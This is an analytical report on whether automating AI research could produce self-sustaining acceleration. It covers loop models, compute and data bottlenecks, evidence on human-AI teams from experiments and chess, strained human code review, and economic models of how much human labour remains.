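The gain is how much a better AI system could raise later research productivity if nothing got in the way. The surviving fraction is the share of that gain that reaches the next system after testing, integration, training and deployment. Hardness is the rate at which further progress gets more difficult.

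Two hypothetical laboratories each have a gain of 2 and a hardness of 1. In the first, people review the agents' proposals quickly and well, so 0.6 of the potential survives. The reproduction number is 1.2, and improvements amplify. The second has removed its staff, and only 0.4 of the potential survives because so many changes fail or break something else. Its reproduction number is 0.8, and improvements fade. The result would be the opposite if slow human review were holding back good work.

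Burtsev calls the surviving fraction *operational closure*, but it can be high in a laboratory whose loop is far from closed.

The fraction can also fall as agents produce more. If reviewers can handle 600 useful proposals a month and the agents write 1,000, the fraction is 0.6. If the agents write 1,500, it falls to 0.4. With the same gain and hardness, the laboratory's figure would drop from 1.2 to 0.8 unless it improved its reviewing.

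In Burtsev's basic model, spending more on research speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number, because it scales up the feedback and the growing difficulty together. The length of the development cycle then limits how fast the effect of an improvement can grow. At a reproduction number of 1.2, the effect can grow by at most 20 per cent per cycle. If a cycle lasts six months, the effect takes at least 1.9 years to double, however much the company spends.

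Several laboratories can also form a self-amplifying loop together even if none could alone. Suppose each improvement at one of two similar laboratories leads, on average, to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.4 at its rival, through published papers, shared software or staff who change jobs. Each laboratory's own loop would fade, but across both laboratories each improvement would lead to 1.1 more, so the combined loop would amplify itself, which measurements inside one laboratory could miss.

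Nobody has measured the gain, surviving fraction or hardness for a real laboratory. Burtsev chose the values in his model to illustrate different kinds of behaviour, so we can learn from it what to measure, but not which side of the threshold the industry is on.

### The case for runaway software progress

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made an influential case in 2025 that better software alone could produce an intelligence explosion. They assume a laboratory where AI already does all the research. If its software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort then rises in proportion to efficiency, so the other two responses multiply to 1 and only the return to research matters.

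With a return of 1.2, doubling the total research done so far makes the software about 2.3 times as efficient. The next doubling requires twice as much research, but 2.3 times as many AI researchers are available to do it, so it takes 13 per cent less time. With a return of 0.83, the number of AI researchers grows only 1.8 times, and the next doubling takes 12 per cent longer. Both calculations assume that the AI researchers don't duplicate one another's work.

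The published estimates fall on both sides of 1. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) lists 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models, alongside Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that with a return of 1.2 to 1.9 and no other bottleneck, full automation would speed up progress tenfold within about a year and a half. Eth and Davidson co-wrote that paper, so it is not independent support for their argument.

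Tadepalli objects that in the standard model, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. This would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model therefore separates *capability*, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, from *efficiency*, the amount of research AI produces on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

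Efficiency and capability must both improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same number of AI researchers over more and more tasks. The share of tasks that only people can do never reaches zero in this model, but progress can still accelerate if that share shrinks fast enough, so the loop could sustain itself while people were still needed.

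Tadepalli's estimate for efficiency is 1.07, just above the threshold of 1, and his estimate for capability is 3.45. He also ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published estimates. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of them, a figure he says is not a probability. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80 per cent of the simulations. No explosions occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, while 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth had one. Measuring that rate better would therefore settle much of the question.

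### Whether research needs more experiments

These calculations leave out the computing power that researchers use for experiments. A million AI researchers would add little if they had to queue for the same chips. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power. If it is above 1, better thinking can make up for fewer experiments. If it is below 1, a shortage of experiments eventually stops extra researchers from helping.

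Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well computing power substitutes for researchers, using the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If the laboratories responded by buying far more computing power per employee, that would suggest the two are good substitutes.

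The first version of Whitfill and Wu's model gives an elasticity of 2.58. If labour and computing power start out equally important, ten times as much labour would raise research effort about 4.6-fold with no extra chips. But models also grew, and a useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as the latest model. When they counted these near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, the estimate fell to about zero, which means extra labour would add nothing without more experiments.

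The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to estimate many of the wages. Based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, they also assumed that research always used a third as much computing power as training. Epoch AI later estimated that final training runs took only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing power that year. Assuming a constant ratio is especially risky for the second version, because it fixes the number of near-frontier experiments that each company could run.

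Small experiments may be enough if their results carry over to large models. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some results from very small models, and that AI might improve these methods. A company could test this by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of AI labour and computing power and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues warn that such trials would be expensive.

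### Ideas that only pay off on bigger computers

Training compute, the computing power used to produce the finished model, could be a separate bottleneck. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) treated most algorithmic improvements as equally useful at every scale and found that changes in how performance improves with scale had contributed very little to progress.

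Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, dispute this. They started from an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, then removed individual improvements from small models to measure each one's effect. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

Most of the missing gain seems to come from ideas that help more at larger scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about an eighth of the computing power of an older design to reach a modest level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a more demanding level. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88 per cent of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

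If they are right, past efficiency gains depended partly on growth in training compute, so a self-sustaining loop would be harder to achieve with a fixed supply of chips. But their largest test model had only 29 million parameters, so the estimate relies on extrapolating to models thousands of times larger. Laboratories may also have found ideas that work at large scale because they were building larger models. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers short of computing power might look instead for ideas that make better use of small training runs.

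Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what the more pessimistic view implies. They assume that the length of task AI can complete grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of computing power. If that length now doubles every four months and computing power starts growing half as fast, it would double only every eight months, even with continued algorithmic research.

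### Data and human judgement

Better algorithms may not help if the model has too little data to learn from. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. Exercises with checkable answers can fill part of the gap in mathematics and programming. AI research also provides quick feedback on many ideas, while biology may depend on slow and expensive laboratory work. The loop could therefore speed up AI research before it improves a model's knowledge of biology.

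Much of what counts as algorithmic progress may also be progress in data. Some data improvements, such as removing bad text from an existing collection, can happen only once. Building better practice environments could continue for longer, and Cunningham and colleagues think AI systems may be able to help.

Human judgement could limit the loop if AI is much better at carrying out ideas than at choosing them. METR researchers tested agents on a public contest to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Interviews with contributors suggested that human work cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. Agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress had roughly levelled off by the time a run had cost a few thousand dollars. They seemed to run out of easy ideas quickly, though the estimate comes from one run on one task.

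Tadepalli is more optimistic. He estimates that each time the length of the tasks AI can handle doubles, AI takes over about 60 per cent of the research work that still needs people. If people do 10 per cent of the work, one doubling leaves them with 4 per cent and another with 1.6 per cent. He measures a task's difficulty by how long an expert takes to finish it, so he may underestimate the difficulty of decisions that experts make quickly. Choosing which of two experiments to run, for example, might take an experienced researcher five minutes but still be too hard for an agent that can write code for a week.

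### The time a round takes

Even with enough chips, data and good ideas, each round of the feedback loop takes time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this time the *generation time*. In the standard model, a return above 1 makes capability reach infinity at a finite date because each doubling takes less time than the last. Ord shows that this can happen only if the generation time also shrinks towards zero.

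If the return is 1.2 and the first doubling takes a year, the eleventh would take three months. But a large training run can already last three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Developers could save time by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by making training more efficient, but nobody knows how much time those methods could save.

A minimum generation time doesn't rule out extremely fast growth. Ord gives the example of a system whose growth rate rises with the logarithm of its capability. It outgrows any exponential curve but never reaches infinity. Whether growth reaches a mathematical singularity is therefore a poor test of whether acceleration would matter in practice.

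### Growth spurts

The loop could also pass the threshold for a while and then fall back below it. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each account for half the cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total cost from 100 to 55, so overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. Another tenfold improvement cuts the cost only to 50.5. Overall efficiency can't rise above twice its starting level unless AI also learns to improve the other process.

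Some improvements have natural limits as well. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, better code can at most double it. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting temporary accelerations "growth spurts". They expect them because AI will probably help more with some parts of training than with others. A company that measured the loop during a spurt could expect the acceleration to continue when the acceleration was about to stall.

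A new approach could start another spurt by opening up easier improvements. In Burtsev's model, a scientific breakthrough lowers hardness and can push the reproduction number back above 1. Progress might then come in spurts, with slower periods while researchers look for the next approach.

### Revenue buys more chips

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed number of chips. In practice, better models attract customers and investors, whose money pays for more computing power, which is used to produce better models. This larger loop can help make acceleration self-sustaining even if software research alone is too weak to do so.

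Rough figures suggest this could matter a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues cite yearly growth of about three times in AI companies' revenue, about three times in algorithmic efficiency, and four to five times in training compute. The growth in efficiency and compute together would add roughly 17 points a year to the capabilities index. If better models caused all the revenue growth, each point would raise revenue by about 6.5 per cent. If spending on training compute rose in proportion to revenue, this loop would have a strength of 0.065 × 6.5, or about 0.42.

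Adding the software loop's 0.56 gives 0.98, just short of the threshold, before counting the extra chips for experiments and research agents. Both numbers in the sum are probably too high. The 0.56 depends on the fourfold productivity gain, and the other number is inflated because revenue also grows as more people hear about existing models and learn to use them. Investors also fund most laboratory spending, and they may provide money before revenue arrives or withdraw it when expectations change. Still, the sum shows that a weak software loop does not by itself rule out acceleration.

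In a 2026 study of innovation networks, Davidson and colleagues extend this reasoning to several kinds of research that help one another. For example, better AI can design better chips, which can run more AI researchers. Chan and colleagues report that, according to the study, automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks remained hard to automate.

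Loops that depend on hardware are slower than those that depend only on software. A company can put a better model to work almost immediately, but building chip factories and data centres takes years. Local opposition can delay construction further, and it led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

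## Judging whether people still improve the result

Whether or not the loop can sustain itself, a company has to decide if the people still in it are improving its models, and it can't tell by watching them work.

### Three scores on the same tasks

To find out whether people still improve the result, the company needs to score people alone, AI alone, and the two together on the same set of tasks. People help only where the two together score higher than the AI alone.

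Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, describe an experiment that made this comparison on several kinds of task, with the same setup and an equally accurate AI each time. Two of the tasks gave opposite results:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photos | 81% correct | 73% | 90% |

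In the hotel task, AI help raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but the AI alone was 4 points more accurate than people and AI together. A company that measured only the gain in people's accuracy would think the partnership worked. In the bird task, people and AI together scored 17 points higher than the AI alone.

If people working with AI outperform people working alone, that shows AI helps people, but not whether people help the AI. The fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported is this kind of comparison, between people with AI and people without it.

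Measuring small differences takes many tasks. Experimenters would need about 1,000 in each condition to tell a score of 69 per cent from one of 73 with reasonable confidence. A fair test also lets the AI working alone spend what the person would have cost. If a reviewer costs $100 an hour, the money for one hour would buy more than four hours of work from agents like those in Anthropic's supervision project, and the extra attempts might improve the AI's score.

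### A hundred experiments from before the coding agents

Vaccaro and her co-authors, in *Nature Human Behaviour*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They compared results using Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. On average, pairs of a person and an AI scored 0.64 above people alone but 0.23 below whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. If scores follow a bell curve, the average pair would beat about 74 per cent of people working alone but only about 41 per cent of the better partner's scores.

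The averages combine two opposite results. When people did better than the AI on their own, pairs beat both by 0.46. When the AI did better, pairs fell 0.54 short of it. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule it. In the hotel task, people probably overruled the AI in the wrong cases.

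Results also varied by the kind of task. Pairs lost 0.27 on decisions, where participants chose from a fixed set of options, and gained 0.19 when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Only 34 results came from creative tasks, too few to rule out a true gain of zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Creative work may be easier to divide, with a person supplying the idea and the AI filling in the routine parts. AI research includes both creative work, such as designing an experiment, and decisions, such as picking which of two experiments to run, so neither average applies to research as a whole.

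*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* offers a less pessimistic reading of the same experiments. Most of them never told participants whether their answers were right, so people had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Human–AI pairs tended to do better in the studies that gave this feedback. Explanations of the AI's answers were associated with gains when people also got feedback and with losses otherwise. This evidence is tentative because the studies also differed in other ways.

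These experiments are dated. The newest appeared in mid-2023, well before coding agents. As models improve, AI overtakes people on more tasks. If the old pattern held, human-AI pairs would go from a gain to a loss on those tasks, even though the people were as good as before. But the pattern comes from comparing different tasks, and it need not hold for a single task as models improve.

### How a better model can lower the joint result

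Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, work out mathematically what could happen to a human–AI pair when the AI improves. In their model, a worker has limited time and chooses how much effort to put into each project. More effort makes a project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects.

Suppose a programmer who works with an AI assistant has 40 hours and spends two on each of 20 projects, of which 90 per cent succeed, giving 18 successes. Her company then buys a better assistant. If she kept working the same way, 95 per cent would succeed, giving 19. Instead she overrates the assistant and spends only 1.6 hours on each project, which lets her take on 25. If only 60 per cent of those succeed, she ends up with 15 successes, three fewer than with the worse assistant.

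In the model, this can happen over a range of AI ability when people overrate the AI. If they judge it accurately, the joint result always improves as the AI does. If they underrate it, the result improves more slowly because they spend too long on each project.

The paradox is a theoretical result, and the paper does not measure actual pairs. But people do misjudge AI. Qi and Wang cite a METR trial in which experienced open-source programmers expected AI tools to make them more than 20 per cent faster. They took 19 per cent longer with the tools, and afterwards still believed they had saved time. Qi and Wang also cite a more encouraging 2024 study of demand planning, where companies forecast what customers will buy. A well-designed process for combining people and machines beat both the machine alone and the usual method of letting people adjust its forecasts.

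For AI research itself, Anthropic's next-step test comes close to comparing a person working with AI to the AI alone, because the human choices in the test came from researchers who were already working with Claude. But the test covered only selected moments.

### Chess, from León to the freestyle tournaments

Chess has the longest record of people and computers working as teams. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. The next year Kasparov introduced Advanced Chess, in which each player consults a chess engine during the game. He and Veselin Topalov tied the first match 3–3 in León, Spain, in June 1998. *Chess of the Future -or- Chess of the Past?* (2010) lists further events in León every June until 2002. Both sides always had an engine, so these events couldn't show whether a person with an engine played better than an engine alone.

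Freestyle chess tournaments came closer, because they allowed any combination of people and machines. Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire, won the first major one in 2005, which had a $10,000 prize. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that they used three computers to beat teams of strong grandmasters. Cramton, the higher rated of the two, was rated 1685. Without a computer, a player at that level would expect to score less than 1 per cent of the points against a grandmaster rated 2500.

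The winners explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They picked candidate moves, usually three or fewer, from their own experience or from moves the engines agreed on. Each explored different lines, and they compared the engines' evaluations of the most promising ones. They knew how each engine tended to misjudge certain positions, and they analyzed past the point where its calculations stopped. Stephen had also tested one of their openings in hundreds of games on the tournament's server.

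On move 23 of a decisive game against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, almost every engine recommended a quiet pawn move. The amateurs moved their queen instead, to make Dobrov misplace his own queen before he could advance his central pawns. They won, although that doesn't prove the queen move was better than the pawn move. Their account suggests that they contributed by preparing openings, deciding what to examine, and knowing when to distrust a program.

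Machines soon did well without such help. The second tournament went to the entry of Hydra, a chess supercomputer. The correspondence grandmaster Arno Nickel reports in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* that an engine running alone on 32 processors came first in qualifying for the sixth. People could still compete, since Vasik Rajlich, who wrote that engine, won the final. By 2017, however, an engine working alone had won a major freestyle event, with the best human-computer team third. Kasparov said that year that he still expected a good operator with an engine to beat the best engine alone.

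These tournaments were not controlled experiments, because the entrants' computers differed and a few games could decide the prize. Still, they show that people working with computers kept an advantage over computers after people playing alone had lost theirs. Eight years after a computer beat the world champion, amateurs with home computers were winning against grandmasters and machines.

### The drawn games of correspondence chess

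Human-computer teams still compete in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines throughout. Jon Edwards, an American champion, writes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses. Edwards won the 32nd, which ended in October 2022, on a tie-break after two wins and 14 draws.

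Draws rose from 75 per cent of games in the 25th world correspondence chess championship final to 93 per cent in the 30th, according to CCLA, an American correspondence chess league. The share fell to 87.5 per cent in the 32nd, but only because one player lost 13 games. Of the 120 games he didn't play in, 116 were draws, or 97 per cent. In a forum thread titled *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, one contributor guessed that the only win might come from someone miscopying an engine's move.

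Edwards thinks people still contribute. In American Chess Magazine (2023), he recommends openings that lead to fixed pawn structures, which leave room for long manoeuvres, even if the engine rates the position as exactly equal. He also says players must give up favourite openings that the engine considers inferior, so part of the skill is keeping human preferences out of the game. *32nd World Correspondence Champion is an American* quotes his account of a game in which he spent 38 moves forcing his opponent to advance a pawn one square. Edwards says no computer would have found the plan, but he didn't win the game.

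The final had no engine playing alone for comparison. If one had entered and drawn all 16 of its games, it would have scored 8 points to Edwards's 9. One of his wins may have come against the player who lost 13 times, but each pair of players met only once, so at least one came against somebody else. His judgement may have earned that win, or his opponent may have made a mistake.

A person may also have little left to add. Nobody can do better than draw against an opponent who makes no mistakes, so a high draw rate means even a real human contribution would rarely change a result.

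### From chess to research

Some research offers the kind of fast feedback that helped Cramton and Stephen learn their engines' weaknesses. An engineer who is speeding up training code can run the new version and see within minutes whether the AI's suggestion worked. A researcher who tries a new model design may wait months for the result, and by then many other things will have changed. People should therefore find it easier to learn when to overrule AI on tasks with fast feedback. But AI can learn from that feedback too, so people's advantage on those tasks may not last.

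Chess differs from research mainly in having a fixed goal. A research team has to choose its problem and notice when its score no longer measures what it cares about. Research also has no equivalent of a draw, where even the best possible play earns only half a point. Chess is therefore good evidence about tasks with a fixed score, such as making a program run faster, but poor evidence about how long people will remain useful in choosing what to work on.

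### Twice the code for reviewers to read

People who no longer write code can still improve it by reviewing it. Anthropic expects its staff to switch entirely from writing code to reviewing it once Claude's code is as good as theirs. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review is already the bottleneck at the company.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar change at a software company whose chief technology officer set out in June 2025 to double output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues can review before the company adopts them). By April 2026, the average active developer was making 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. Comparing developers with colleagues in the same month, the researchers attribute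 a rise of roughly 1.5 times to AI, though other methods give smaller estimates.

Total volume grew more than threefold, while the number of people reviewing grew only by half, so each reviewer's load doubled:

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | 19% | 84% |
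| Pull requests merged into the code | 91% | 85% |

People reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before, but the total was 3.1 times as large, so the share they reviewed fell. About nine times as many pull requests as before received no human review.

Quality did not visibly suffer. The merge rate fell by 6 points, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change declined slightly. Either the lost human reviews had been preventing few faults that developers would quickly undo, or the AI reviewers caught those faults instead. But slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain, wouldn't show up in these figures. The company also had no randomly chosen group of changes that only AI reviewed, so the study can't show how much the remaining human reviews contributed.

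AI-written changes also took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to adoption, although they went through no more rounds of revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a larger analysis, covering 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that in open-source projects, where volunteers often do the reviewing, most pull requests that people make with AI close without explicit review.

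### Slow down, review less, or let AI review

A company whose reviewers can't keep up must slow down to their pace, adopt some changes that nobody has read, or have AI do some of the reviewing. *The Final Bottleneck* gives the example of the open-source project Pi, which slows down by automatically closing pull requests from people its maintainers don't yet trust. The company that He and colleagues describe let AI review and approve many changes. AI review is becoming common, and Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites GitHub's report that more than one in five reviews on its platform now involves an AI agent.

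Suppose agents write 300 changes a month and 15 of them contain a serious fault. Staff can review 100 changes properly and find 80 per cent of the faults in what they read. An AI reviewer reads everything and finds 60 per cent. If the company fixes every fault it finds, the choices compare as follows:

| Policy | Changes adopted | Faults that get through | Faults per 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
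| Slow down to 100 changes | 100 | 1 | 1.0 |
| People review 100, nobody reads the rest | 300 | 11 | 3.7 |
| AI reviews everything, with no people | 300 | 6 | 2.0 |
| AI reviews everything, then people review a random 100 | 300 | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| AI reviews everything, then people review the 100 it is least sure of | 300 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

The last row assumes that all six faults the AI missed are among the 100 changes it was least sure of. If the AI was confident about the faulty changes instead, reviewers would never see them, and all six faults would get through, as they would without human review. So how much reviewers add depends partly on how well the AI can tell when it might be wrong.

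Anthropic says an automated Claude review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. People had let all of those bugs through, so the figure shows that AI adds something to human review. To know what people add to AI review, the company would need to count the bugs that people caught and Claude would have missed.

A company could measure whether people still improve the result by planting known faults in changes that its AI reviewer has already approved, then counting how many of those faults human reviewers find. Without such a test, the company may never find out. Qi and Wang cite a theoretical study in which people who supervise a machine fail to learn whether it is better than they are, partly because they check its work in biased ways.

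More reliable AI can make it harder to give people a reason to stay vigilant. If one change in 20 has a fault, a reviewer who reads 20 changes a day will see about one fault a day. If the rate falls to one in 2,000, she will see one about every 100 working days, and may stop looking carefully. Deliberately adding faults to some of the changes would give her more to find.

### Whether reviewers keep their skill

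Reviewers may also get worse at finding faults if AI does the writing and debugging that programmers learn from. He and colleagues cite research in which the ability to evaluate and debug AI-written code is found mostly among experienced developers, and access to AI widens the gap between them and beginners. They also cite a warning that sustained reliance on AI can erode such skills, but it comes from a conceptual framework and is not based on measurements.

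Controlled studies of radiologists, cited by Qi and Wang, show a more immediate effect. Wrong AI outputs led some radiologists to get decisions wrong that they would otherwise have got right, and AI help improved some radiologists' performance while making others worse. These results concern judgement while looking at the AI's answer, and they don't show that the radiologists had lost skill, because they might do as well as ever without it.

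Some evidence counts against the gloomier view. He and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which developers took over code that others had written with AI help, and found it no harder to maintain. This is evidence about the code more than about its reviewers' skill, but reviewers would have an easier job if AI-written code stayed readable. The reanalysis of Vaccaro and colleagues' experiments also found an apparent benefit from feedback, which suggests that people can get better at judging AI if they learn how its answers turned out.

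To measure loss of skill, an employer could randomly assign programmers to work with or without AI for six months, then have both groups look for the same 20 planted faults without AI. If those who had worked without AI found 12 on average and the others found 10, using AI would have reduced their skill at finding faults by a sixth. Asking the programmers whether their skill had declined wouldn't be enough, since those in METR's trial misjudged even their own speed.

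The employer should also test everyone at the start, because otherwise it couldn't tell experienced reviewers who had got worse from beginners who had never learned. Repeating the test after a few weeks of unaided practice would show how quickly the skill returns, which affects the level at which human involvement can settle.

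## Calculating where human involvement would settle

Even a company that knows exactly what its people add has to decide how many to keep. That depends on how valuable their work becomes as AI does more of everything else, and on how fast AI takes over their work too.

### The slowest step

Suppose a project's steps must be done one after another and take 100 days, with people doing five days of the work and AI the other 95. If a new model does the AI's part 100 times faster, that part takes 0.95 days and the whole project takes 5.95. The project runs about 17 times faster, and people's share of the total time rises from 5 to 84 per cent, although their work still takes five days.

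Amdahl's law gives the general rule. If people's part takes a fraction *p* of the original time and everything else becomes *s* times faster:

speed-up = 1 / (*p* + (1 − *p*)/*s*)

However large *s* gets, the speed-up can't exceed 1/*p*, which is 20 here.

Faster AI makes people's time more valuable. Before the new model arrived, doing the human part in half the time would have shortened the project by 2.5 per cent. Now it would shorten the project by 42 per cent, so the company has good reason to hire more people for that part and relieve them of all other work. But the company also has more to gain from replacing them. If AI could do the human part 100 times faster too, the project would take one day instead of nearly six. Before the new model, replacing people would have saved less than five days out of 100.

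Economic history suggests that this reward is large. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that American businesses would have lost 87 per cent of their productivity growth since 1950 if machines had kept improving but had never spread to new tasks, because the tasks that people still did would soon have limited the gains from better machines. The figure is preliminary and rests on what they call a "heroic measurement", in which they asked ChatGPT when machines took over each task.

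Anthropic has seen bottlenecks move this way outside code review. Its staff now come up with far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue. In Project Glasswing, a security programme, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks, and patching them became the slow step.

Amdahl's law assumes that nobody can skip or shorten the slow step. If people spend the five days reviewing code, and the company reviews only a fifth of the changes instead, the human part takes one day and the whole project takes about two. Whether this is wise depends on what the unreviewed changes contain.

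### When AI labour becomes plentiful

People can account for most of a project's time and little of its cost, or the reverse. Their share of the cost depends on the elasticity of substitution between human and AI labour, written σ. In the standard formula, with equal weights on the two kinds of labour:

human cost / AI cost = (human labour / AI labour)^((σ − 1)/σ)

The calculation assumes that a company pays for human and AI labour according to how much a little more of each would add to output. Suppose a laboratory starts with equal amounts of both, and its AI labour then grows to 1,000 times its human labour.

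| Elasticity of substitution | Human share of cost | Growth in research output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 266 times |
| 1 | 50% | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 2 times |

People supply about 0.1 per cent of the labour in every row. At an elasticity of 2, agents can do most of what people did, so another person adds little. At 0.5, the agents have far more capacity than the staff can direct or check, so another agent adds almost nothing, while another person adds a great deal. People's share of the cost falls from 68 per cent at an elasticity of 0.9 to 35 per cent at 1.1, so even a fairly good estimate of the elasticity might not be enough to tell whether people would account for most of the cost.

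The project with the hundredfold speed-up fits the same formula. With an elasticity of 0.5 and weights of 5 and 95 instead of equal ones, the human share is again 84 per cent.

Cost shares show how much people matter at the margin. As Cunningham and colleagues explain, if a company minimises its costs, an input's share of spending equals the elasticity of output with respect to that input. If people accounted for 50 per cent of spending, 1 per cent more human labour would raise research output by half a per cent. Even if the company misjudges its needs, the shares reflect what it believes about them. But AI companies don't publish what they spend on running agents for research, so outsiders can't yet calculate the shares.

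### How people can keep most of the income with few of the tasks

Economists have studied a similar problem for whole economies. William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with fast-growing productivity, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while slower ones grow. The output of the fast industries becomes cheap, and people spend more of their income on things that are still hard to produce.

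Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply this to automation. In their model, production requires a fixed range of tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, so plenty of one can't make up for a lack of another. People do each task until machines can. If machines do a fraction *b* of the tasks and the elasticity is 0.5, then:

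machines' income / people's income = (*b*/(1 − *b*))² × (human labour / machine capacity)

Automating more tasks raises machines' share of income, while adding machines without automating more tasks lowers it because their output becomes cheap. When machines do 90 per cent of the tasks, people earn two-thirds of all income if machine capacity is 162 times human labour. When machines do 99 per cent, their capacity has to be about 19,600 times human labour for people to keep that share. If it stayed at 162 times, people's share would fall to less than 2 per cent.

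In one simulation, Aghion and colleagues have machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. The automated share of tasks approaches 100 per cent, but machines' share of income levels off at about a third, and people keep earning the rest from a shrinking set of tasks. If automation is too fast relative to investment in machines, machines' share of income can instead rise to 100 per cent.

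The model works similarly for research. If machines take over some research tasks but then stop taking over more, progress gets a lasting boost, but the number of researchers limits it again. If machines keep taking over tasks, the same researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and progress can continue without more people. The human share of a laboratory's tasks could therefore approach zero while the human share of its costs stays high.

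### What happens when no necessary task is left

People keep their income in that simulation because there are always some tasks that machines can't do. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Restrepo, a Yale economist on an advisory council for Anthropic, asks what follows if AI can eventually do everything, given enough computing power. He distinguishes two kinds of work. An economy can't keep growing without more *bottleneck work*, unless the price of that work rises without limit. It can keep growing with a fixed amount of *supplementary work*. He suggests that bottleneck work might include producing energy and advancing science, while supplementary work might include crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics.

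He proves that AI eventually does at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose agents did everything in a laboratory except judge results, because judging took them enormous amounts of computing power. As the laboratory bought more chips, it would produce more results but couldn't judge any more of them than before. At some point it would gain by using some of the chips to judge results, however inefficiently. People could keep judging results alongside the agents, but their capacity would no longer limit progress.

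From then on, the cost of replacement computing power caps what people can earn. If replicating an hour of a researcher's work takes $40 of computing power, no company that is minimising its costs will pay her more than $40 an hour. Human and AI labour now simply add up, and the human share of income can be no higher than:

computing power needed to replicate people's work / (that amount + all the computing power in use)

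If it would take 100 chips to replicate the staff's work and the laboratory uses 900, the staff can receive at most 10 per cent of the income. If the laboratory uses 99,900 chips, that limit drops to 0.1 per cent, but their pay needn't have fallen, because total income has grown.

People's income can look secure until shortly before this happens. When algorithms are the constraint in Restrepo's model, a skill that nobody can automate yet may earn a large premium, which disappears as soon as somebody works out how to automate it. When computing power is the constraint, AI takes over gradually, starting with the tasks that need the least computing power. So a laboratory that spends more on its researchers every year may be approaching a stable level of human involvement, or it may be one discovery away from not needing them.

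Restrepo disagrees with Aghion and colleagues more about what AI will be able to do than about economics. People can keep a large share of income if there is always some necessary task that AI can't do. Otherwise, their share falls towards zero, even if some of them keep working.

### Why a better AI might still leave people work

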